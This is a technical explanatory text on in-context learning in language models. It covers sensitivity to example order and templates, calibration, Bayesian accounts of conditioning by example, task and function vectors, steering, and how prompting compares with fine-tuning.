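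Larger models were less sensitive to the order of examples on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% on telling subjective from objective sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model, and the rankings for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05.

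Order matters less in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano with 8 to 28 demonstrations, combining ten sets of demonstrations with ten orders for each dataset. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the demonstrations gave 2.3. They stress how close these figures are, but both are also small. With 500 test questions and an accuracy of around 80%, random changes in individual answers could produce up to 1.8 points. Not all of the variation is noise, because Li and colleagues found good orders by trying many on separate labelled questions. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

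### Frequent answers, recent answers and calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, attribute much of this instability to three biases in GPT-3. The model tends to repeat answers frequent in the prompt, answers near its end, and words common in training text. When they gave the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive, so the last example outweighed the three before it. Reversing the order of a prompt with one negative and one positive review lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. With four reviews, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

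The tendency to repeat also explains why one demonstration can be worse than none. On a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only answer it had seen. The preference for common words also appeared on this test, where GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" although the two topics were equally common.

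Together, the biases mostly shift the probabilities for all the test inputs in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews. But its probabilities still separated positive from negative reviews quite well, and raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the right cut-off without any labelled data. They put an input with no content where the new review would go:

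```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A Sentiment:
```

Nothing in "N/A" favours either answer, so an unbiased model would give each of them 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". Calibration divides each answer's probability for a real input $x$ by its probability for the empty one:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

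Suppose the next review is "The jokes rarely land", and the model gives "Positive" 58% and "Negative" 42%. Without calibration the answer is "Positive". The calibrated scores are

$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} \approx 0.94 \quad \text{for Positive}, \qquad \frac{0.42}{0.382} \approx 1.10 \quad \text{for Negative}$$

and the answer becomes "Negative". A review with 80% for "Positive" would score 1.29 against 0.52 and keep its label. With two labels, the division amounts to moving the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%. It resembles the correction in the original GPT-3 tests, which divided by an answer's probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Here the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the estimate includes the bias that they create. It has to be repeated whenever the demonstrations, their order or the template change.

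Calibration raised accuracy by as much as 30 points and usually made it vary less between sets of demonstrations. When Lu and colleagues calibrated GPT-2's answers for every order of two demonstrations, accuracy rose a great deal but still varied widely with the order. Some orders probably make the model worse at telling the inputs apart, and moving the cut-off between answers can't fix that.

Lu and colleagues preferred to look for a good order. They had noticed that bad orders usually led the model to give nearly the same label to everything. So they had the model write new inputs of its own, classified these with each order of the demonstrations, and computed the entropy of the predicted labels:

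$$-\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of inputs that received label $v$. For two labels, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33. Choosing orders with high entropy raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations, but it assumes that the labels are about equally common. On a hate speech dataset where most posts are harmless, an even split would mean that some harmless posts had been labelled hateful.

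### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Calibration changes only how researchers read the model's probabilities. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, go further and argue that much of the reported sensitivity to templates comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven instruction-tuned models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates each. The conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the output for an answer in a set format. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each output matched the correct answer.

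Gemma 2 9B's conventional accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The templates may explain why the conventional scores were so erratic. One of them asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model that complies puts its probability on the word "I", but the scoring compares the options, so the score is a poor measure of which option the model would have chosen. Older models' scores also became more stable with the judge, so the stability doesn't depend on using a newer, better model. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

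The paper reports a range of 17 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 for Gemma's accuracy with the judge, but these can't both be right. Twelve values with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least $17/\sqrt{24} \approx 3.5$. A range of 1.7 points would fit the reported standard deviation, and the averages look stable either way.

However, stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets questions 1 to 50 out of a hundred right with one template, and questions 26 to 75 right with another, it scores 50% both times, but the results differ on half of the questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of the questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and on 73% over all six benchmarks. So whether the answer was judged right depended on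 the template for about one question in four, though Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement. The models always took the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured this more directly in four models. On average, 54% of the variability for individual test questions came from the interaction between the template and the question. On WiC, the word-sense test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, the share exceeded 70%. A template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. Someone who tests a few templates and keeps the one with the highest average will therefore still get some wrong answers that another template would have got right.

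It is unclear how far the results of Hua and colleagues apply to conditioning by example, because only one of their benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems, used demonstrations, and all their models were instruction-tuned. A base model that has read several demonstrations normally puts its answer right after the last field name, in the position that is scored. Sclar and colleagues obtained their main figures by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, so a failure to find the answer in the output can't explain them. A misplaced cut-off could explain some of them, since calibration helps with this kind of comparison.

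Still, Sclar and colleagues' results depend heavily on the scoring method. When they checked whether the output began with the right answer, instead of scoring by probability, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy was then closely tied to whether the model gave any valid answer. For the task in the top row of the table above, the ranking of the two layouts reversed. The layout without colons fell from 82.6% by probability to 33.2% by matching text, while the layout with colons rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. It therefore makes little sense to call either layout better without naming the scoring method. But the spread was large with both methods.

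In *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026), most of the effect came from outputs in the wrong format. Mehta put questions from seven tests into five templates that asked for different forms of answer, and ran them on four instruction-tuned models. The accuracy gap between the best and worst templates averaged 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76 points for Phi-4. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of outputs from which the software could extract an answer. When a template asked for JSON with no other markup, Phi-4 still began 85% of its outputs with a code marker. The software could read only 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%. The limit of 24 tokens per output may also have cut off answers that came late.

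Some such failures are more than artefacts. Phi-4 may well have been able to answer correctly, but it did not follow the template's instructions. A program that expects plain JSON would fail on these outputs just as the scoring software did.

### Demonstrations and newer models

Demonstrations can reduce the effect of the template. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity dropped substantially when one demonstration was added to a prompt that had none. This may be because a single example shows what form the answer should take, which some templates specify less clearly than others. The study also found that sensitivity fell as model size increased, and that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the corresponding base models.

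In an older comparison that Sadrieh cites, the standard deviation between wordings was slightly higher for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model than for the 7-billion-weight one. Sadrieh also found that for 57% of the trainable weights, at least two wordings of the same example called for changes in opposite directions. This may explain why ordinary training on many wordings does not solve the problem of sensitivity to wording. A training method that resolves these conflicts nearly halved the variation for individual questions in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

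Much of the recent work still measures older models. Mehta's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest one Hua and colleagues tested came out in April 2025. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best everywhere, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. A review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), concludes that later models depend less on carefully written examples but are still sensitive to phrasing and to the output format requested. That seems plausible, but it is a reviewer's assessment, and the size of the effect in the strongest models of 2026 remains uncertain.

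### Classification, questions and writing

The effects of template and order depend on the kind of task. In classification, every test input has the same few possible answers, so a small shift in probability from one label to another can change many answers at once. Calibration therefore helps most in classification. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-3's accuracy with four demonstrations, before and after calibration.

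| Task | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, four labels | 175 billion | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Types of question, six labels | 175 billion | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| Film reviews, two labels | 175 billion | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Completing a fact | 175 billion | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| Finding a film's genre in a sentence | 13 billion | 57.9 | 58.9 |
| Finding a departure date in a sentence | 13 billion | 98.0 | 97.8 |

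These biases also affect questions with open answers. When the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights completed facts after four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last of the four answers by 16.1 percentage points and the first by 8.5. Larger models seem to need less correction. In the tests by Li and colleagues, order mattered somewhat less for mathematics problems than for most of the classification tasks. The standard deviations were 1.4 and 1.7 points for mathematics and up to 2.7 for classification. The choice of demonstrations mattered about 46% more than their order for mathematics, but only 9% more for classification.

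There is little evidence on open-ended writing. The benchmarks that Hua and colleagues call open-ended require a phrase, a fact or the solution to a problem. Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 17 tasks that require a whole sentence, such as continuing a story, and scored the output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference text. With five demonstrations, a quarter of the tasks had a spread between layouts of at least 0.098 on a measure of shared wording, and at least 0.09 on a measure of similar meaning. These figures can't be compared directly with points of accuracy, because scores on such measures fall within only part of the scale and a good sentence may share few words with the reference.

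The scoring also left out some of the effects a layout might have. Sclar and colleagues limited the output to 50 tokens and ignored everything after the first line break, because the models often went on to invent another example. A layout that led a model to write three paragraphs instead of one would not have changed the score, although someone who had asked for a story would notice the difference.

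## How examples accumulate into a task inside the model

A model that gives "positive" its ordinary meaning after four examples with flipped labels may give it the opposite meaning after forty. One explanation is that the model treats each example as evidence about which task the text contains, and the evidence for the unusual task eventually outweighs the prior expectation that the label has its ordinary meaning.

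Bayes' rule shows how much evidence that takes. Let $O$ be the ordinary task, $U$ the unusual one and $D$ the demonstrations in the prompt, and suppose there are no other candidates. If the examples are independent of each other once the task is fixed, and both tasks make the same inputs equally likely, then

$$\log \frac{P(U \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(U)}{P(O)} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, U)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, O)}$$

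The first term on the right is the prior, expressed as log odds, and each example adds one term to the sum.

Suppose the prior odds of the unusual task are 1 to 99, and each example is twice as likely under the unusual task as under the ordinary one. Each example then doubles the odds. The last column shows how many examples would be needed to reach the same probability if the total evidence grew only with the square root of the number of examples.

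| Examples | Odds for the unusual task | Its probability | Examples needed with square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 9 |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% | 36 |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 49 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 100 |

The odds become even after $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ examples, or after about 44 with square-root growth. In the first case, every example carries the same amount of evidence, but the first raises the probability by 1 percentage point, the seventh by 17 and the eleventh by 4. A graph of the probability is therefore S-shaped, and the model could appear to be ignoring the examples during the long flat start.

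The answers can change even more abruptly than the probability. A Bayesian predictor averages over the tasks:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = P(y \mid x, U)\,P(U \mid D) + P(y \mid x, O)\,P(O \mid D)$$

Suppose the unusual task labels a good review "negative" two times in three, and the ordinary task does so one time in three. The probability of "negative" is then 46% after six examples and 52% after seven. Software that always picks the more probable label would switch every good review from "positive" to "negative" after the seventh example.

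### Where the candidate tasks come from

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a base model learns to weigh tasks against each other by learning to predict ordinary text, without being trained specifically to do so. Most documents keep to one subject and form, which the paper calls a latent concept. For example, a short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can infer the concept from the opening. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same inference makes "Polish" likely.

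However, a list of examples is not a biography. After "German", a biography goes on to an occupation, not to Gandhi, so the text is improbable at every join between examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples, $\theta$ any other concept, and $k$ the number of tokens in each example. Their condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

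The left side adds up how strongly, on average, each token in an example favours the right concept over the other one. The right side is an upper limit on the error that the unnatural starts and separators can cause. If the condition holds for every other concept, the model's prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the left side larger. Input tokens count as well as answer tokens, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that the kind of input matters even when the labels are random.

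The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt occurred in training. It also assumes that the text comes from hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than real language. These models move at random between unseen states and emit a token from each.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with their length. When they trained a model on text from only one concept, or on random sequences, more examples did not help.

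Examples also failed to help with five concepts that were absent from the training text, as one would expect from a model that can only choose from a fixed list. But large language models can do more. The Llama 2 models that learned to tell two strangers' messages apart used a mapping that could not have appeared in their training data. Lin and Lee's version of the theory, in which each group of tasks covers a continuous range, allows for this. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor on kinds of function that were absent from their training data.

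Xie and colleagues also report that larger transformers made better use of examples even when they predicted ordinary text no better. The evidence for this is weak. In the comparison the researchers highlight, accuracy rose from 81.2% (with an uncertainty of 7.1 points) with 12 layers to 84.7% (with an uncertainty of 3.4 points) with 16.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Early models could take in too few examples to show how evidence builds up over a long prompt. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) got around a 2,048-token window by having the model process the examples in separate groups, then letting the test input draw on all the groups at once. The method had to multiply the weight of the test input's own tokens by the number of groups, because the model otherwise attended too much to the examples and too little to the test input.

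Using up to 1,000 examples raised classification scores by 3 to 5 points compared with filling a single context window with examples. On a test that sorts questions into six types, a model with 13 billion weights scored 81.4% with 116 examples and 85.1% with 1,000. The results also depended less on which examples Hao and colleagues drew. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice tests, where a larger model helped more than extra examples.

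Longer context windows have since made the workaround unnecessary. Performance kept improving with dozens to hundreds of examples in studies including *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024). *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained an average of 17 points over zero-shot prompting when using the best number of examples for each dataset. Gemini gained about 21 points for every tenfold increase in examples on satellite images, but only 2 on a dataset about drugs.

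More examples do not help with every task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini's accuracy rose steadily on a dialogue classification task and on questions about dates, but not on two tasks that needed more reasoning. The odds formula suggests this may be because extra examples can show the model which task to do, but the model may still be unable to do it.

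Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a version of the formula could predict the whole curve. They asked models whether they would say various statements. The demonstrations were earlier questions of the same kind, answered as a persona would answer them, such as someone interested in science. The persona answered "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word. They tested 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and drew 100 random sequences for each.

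They also influenced the models from inside. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Bigelow and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states for answers that fit the persona and for answers that did not. They then added this difference, multiplied by a strength $m$, to the hidden state at one layer. Researchers call this steering. The formula for the log odds of the persona's answer after $N$ examples is

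$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the prior, the second term is the evidence from the examples, and the third is the effect of steering. The exponent allows for examples that count for less the later they come. If the $n$th example adds evidence in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total grows roughly as

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

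With $\alpha = 0$, every example counts equally, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the square-root growth in the table. In this formula, steering has the same effect as changing the prior. If a steering vector tripled prior odds of 1 to 99, the number of examples needed for even odds would fall from about 44 to about 25 under square-root growth.

The results followed S-shaped curves, and steering shifted the curves towards fewer or more examples. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five main personas, such as one that believes life has no meaning. The correlation was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-weight version, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas the smaller model already favoured, such as one interested in science.

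Bigelow and colleagues then borrowed a test with flipped labels from Agarwal and colleagues. The model had to classify sentences from financial news after seeing examples in which "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. The correlation was 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than it had for the personas. The flipped meaning may have had a lower prior, or each example may have added less evidence. Either way, this is another reason to doubt that Krishna Kumar's eight examples were enough.

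With a correlation of 0.98, the formula describes these curves well, but nobody has shown that it can predict how many examples a new task will need. Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to the behaviour they wanted to explain, and tested the fit on steering strengths they had left out, not on new personas or longer prompts. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual ones.

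### A vector in place of the examples

If the examples add up to a task, a trace of that task should be present in the hidden states. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found one that they could move from one prompt to another. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Copy the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
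3. Give the model only "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. Replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy, and let the model continue.

The model can now answer "Yellow". The vector cannot contain anything about corn, because the first prompt ended with a plum.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, on seven models with up to 30 billion weights. With the vector, the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, while accuracy without either was 10 to 20%. The researchers also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a prompt about capitalizing letters, LLaMA 7B gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

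Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry this information. They gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer showed the task, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct prompts. The more a replacement raised the probability of the right answer, the more important they judged that head to be. For GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most important of its 448 heads and called the sum a function vector.

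They then added this vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. With no demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages count only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

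For simple tasks, a model can condense several examples into a vector that no longer depends on them. The vector is closer to the name of a task than to instructions for doing it. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the later layers carry out the task once the vector has selected it. A vector for French translation works only if the model already knows French. The experiments therefore fit task recognition better than the learning of a new mapping, and they do not show that the vector represents probabilities for several tasks.

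Task vectors fail when the right operation depends on the input. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA 7B had to swap the case of letters, so that "a" became "A" and "B" became "b". With ten demonstrations, it got every letter right. With the task vector, its accuracy was only 55%, because it produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. Task vectors for converting case in only one direction scored 91% and 99%.

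Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the others. In a simplified transformer, one example limits the model to a rule of the form $W = uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors, so the output is always a multiple of $u$. If $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both must be multiples of $u$, and therefore of each other, so $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Copying a letter has the first form, and antonyms perhaps resemble the second. These were the two-way tasks on which the vector did nearly as well as demonstrations, with 98% against 100% for copying and 73% against 83% for antonyms.

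Tasks that require processing a whole sequence cause similar problems. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared both kinds of vector with their own richer method, the task operator. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy in percent. Only the prompts in the first column include demonstrations. The methods in the last three columns each extracted their information from eight demonstrations.

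| Task | Eight demonstrations | Nothing added | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing to capitals | 100 | 0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Translation | 68.8 | 0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 76.6 | 0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Reversing a sequence | 67.2 | 0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| School arithmetic | 90.8 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if using it gives higher accuracy than zero-shot prompting and comes close to the accuracy with demonstrations. By that standard, Qwen3 8B forms one for capital letters but not for reversing a sequence.

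The task operator starts from an exact identity. If $u'$ is the output an attention head would have with the demonstrations hidden, its output with them visible is

$$u = w\,u' + c$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and $c$ is what the head takes from the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $c$ over other inputs and applied them at every layer and position. Because $w$ multiplies a term that depends on the new input, the effect also depends on that input.

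The operator's effect also depends on where it is applied. When Xiong and colleagues stopped applying it to the tokens of the input sequence, the smaller Qwen3 4B's accuracy at reversing the sequence fell from 39.1% to 8.6%, but its accuracy on the capital-letter task stayed at 100%. The model apparently represents some tasks in one place in its hidden states and spreads others over the whole input.

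Information can also build up in the hidden states without the model using it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a grid and showed models the words along a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The hidden states of the words came to mirror the grid. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to another word. On a grid of 16 squares, they answered correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed the coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not too hard. Leading reasoning models succeeded only some of the time.

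Conversely, steering can succeed when an attempt to read the task from the hidden states fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares steering with the logit lens, a method that translates hidden states into words. When the task was to give a word's first letter, steering an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with the function vector scored 1.00, while the logit lens scored 0.08. Failing to read a task from the hidden states is therefore poor evidence that the task is absent.

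### Order effects and the limits of a good fit

The odds formula adds up the evidence from the examples, so their order should not affect the result. Real models change their answers when the order changes, so they cannot be exact Bayesian predictors for independent examples. The small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained were also sensitive to order, with accuracy differing by 10 to 40 points between orderings of the same four examples.

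Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. It means that data a model invents for itself should not change its predictions on average. Suppose a coin has shown seven heads in ten tosses, and a Bayesian predictor started with every bias equally likely. It gives heads a probability of $(7+1)/(10+2) = 2/3$ on the next toss. If it first invents an eleventh toss, the probability of heads on the twelfth becomes 9/13 after an invented head and 8/13 after an invented tail. The average is still the same:

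$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{8}{13} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 the results of 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. When the models generated 25 more tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, more of them fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Falck and colleagues conclude that conditioning by example is not Bayesian.

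Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian but ask how much the difference costs. They measure the cost as the extra bits needed to encode the outcomes with the model's probabilities $q$ instead of the Bayesian ones $b$. For a model that reads the examples in an order $g$, the average cost splits into two parts:

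$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

The first part is the penalty for the predictions averaged over all orders, $\bar q$. The second, $J$, is the extra penalty for using a single order, which is zero if the order makes no difference. After 256 results from a simulated coin, the total penalty per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight version, compared with the one bit needed to encode a fair coin toss. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the plain frequencies of heads and tails, especially after few tosses.

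A model's predictions can be only slightly worse in bits than the Bayesian ones and still depend heavily on the order of the examples. Suppose the Bayesian probability of "positive" is 50%, and the model gives 40% with one order and 60% with the other. The average is exactly right, and each prediction is only 0.03 bits worse than the Bayesian one, but the model's answer depends entirely on the order. Chlon and colleagues therefore have a good reply if the aim is to predict well on average, but it is little help to someone who needs the same answer from the same examples. Their closest matches also come from coins and dice, where the right calculation is much simpler than choosing among the tasks in a model's training text.

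Even if a network's predictions matched Bayesian predictions perfectly, that would not show that it computes a posterior, meaning a probability for each candidate task. A program can predict a coin's next toss by counting the heads so far, adding one, and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. Its predictions are exactly Bayesian, but it stores only two counts and no probabilities for the coin's possible biases. A language model may likewise produce Bayesian-looking answers another way, for example by copying labels from similar examples or, as some researchers propose, by a process like gradient descent.

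For a similar reason, the S-shaped curves are weak evidence. A language model calculates a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, so the log odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between their scores. Anything that steadily increases this difference will produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not the model is weighing tasks. The sub-linear growth in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted does not follow from Bayes' rule, which gives $\alpha = 0$ for independent examples of equal strength. They added it because earlier studies had found that language models behave that way.

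## How conditioning on examples differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by gradient descent. If the demonstrations in a prompt set off a similar process inside the model, conditioning on them would be a temporary form of fine-tuning. The two methods look quite different from the outside. Suppose a company has ten customer messages, each marked "urgent" or "not urgent", and wants a model to mark new ones.

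### The same ten examples in a prompt and in training

To condition the model, software puts the ten marked messages and a new one into a prompt and runs the model over the whole text.

To fine-tune the model, software runs it on one message without the other nine and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. A second computation then works backwards through the network and finds how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses make up the gradient. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

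$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The software does this for all ten messages, usually in several passes. After that, the changed model receives each new message without the ten examples.

| | Ten examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the ten examples |
|---|---|---|
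| What changes | the hidden states for this one text | the weights |
| How long it lasts | until the prompt ends | until someone restores the old weights |
| Cost before the first use | none | several training passes over the examples |
| Cost of each new message | reading eleven messages | reading one message |
| Removing an example | delete its lines and run the prompt again | go back to the old weights and train on the other nine |

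A prompt stops affecting the model once it is removed, unless someone saves part of its effect, for instance as a task vector. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which apply to every later prompt. This makes it suitable for setting a model's general behavior, but training for one task can also affect others.

The costs are easy to estimate. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, reckon that a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on it. If the ten examples contain $T$ tokens in all, they add $2NT$ operations to every use of the prompt. Training on them in $E$ passes costs $6NTE$ operations once. Fine-tuning has therefore paid for itself after

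$$\frac{6NTE}{2NT} = 3E$$

uses, regardless of how many examples there are or how long they are. With 40 passes, that is 120 new messages. The estimate leaves out the work of finding a good learning rate.

It also ignores that software commonly stores what the attention heads need from the demonstrations and reuses it for every new message. This works because a model's hidden states at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Reuse saves most of the computation but takes up memory. For GPT-3, ten demonstrations of 50 tokens each would need about 4.7 gigabytes at full numerical precision, and Liu and colleagues calculate that 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would need 144 gigabytes.

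"Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning" compares a fine-tuned model, T0, with GPT-3 given a typical 41 demonstrations in its prompt. T0 was more accurate (72.4% against 66.6%) and needed about 1,300 times fewer operations per answer. Leaving out the demonstrations accounts for only a factor of 40, and the rest is because T0 is a sixteenth of GPT-3's size and uses only half of its own weights on each token. T0 had also already been trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, so the difference in accuracy isn't due to the method alone. The fine-tuning left T0's original weights unchanged and added small vectors that rescale its hidden values. These vectors take up 4.2 megabytes per task, and software can swap them as easily as prompts.

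Anyone can delete one demonstration from a prompt and see exactly what difference it made. Removing an example after fine-tuning is harder because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Undoing one example's own steps would leave its influence on all the later ones. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model for each number of examples, restarting from the original weights each time.

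### Gradient descent in a single attention layer

The claim that conditioning is hidden gradient descent began with a much simpler problem than marking messages. Suppose each example is a pair of numbers and the rule is $y = wx$, with $w$ unknown. Start with $w = 0$, measure the squared error on $n$ examples, and take one gradient step. The new weight and the prediction for a new input $x$ are

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 x = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i x)$$

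Without using $w$, the second formula multiplies each example's answer by a measure of how well that example's input matches the new one, then adds up the results. An attention head does much the same when it compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them in proportion to the match.

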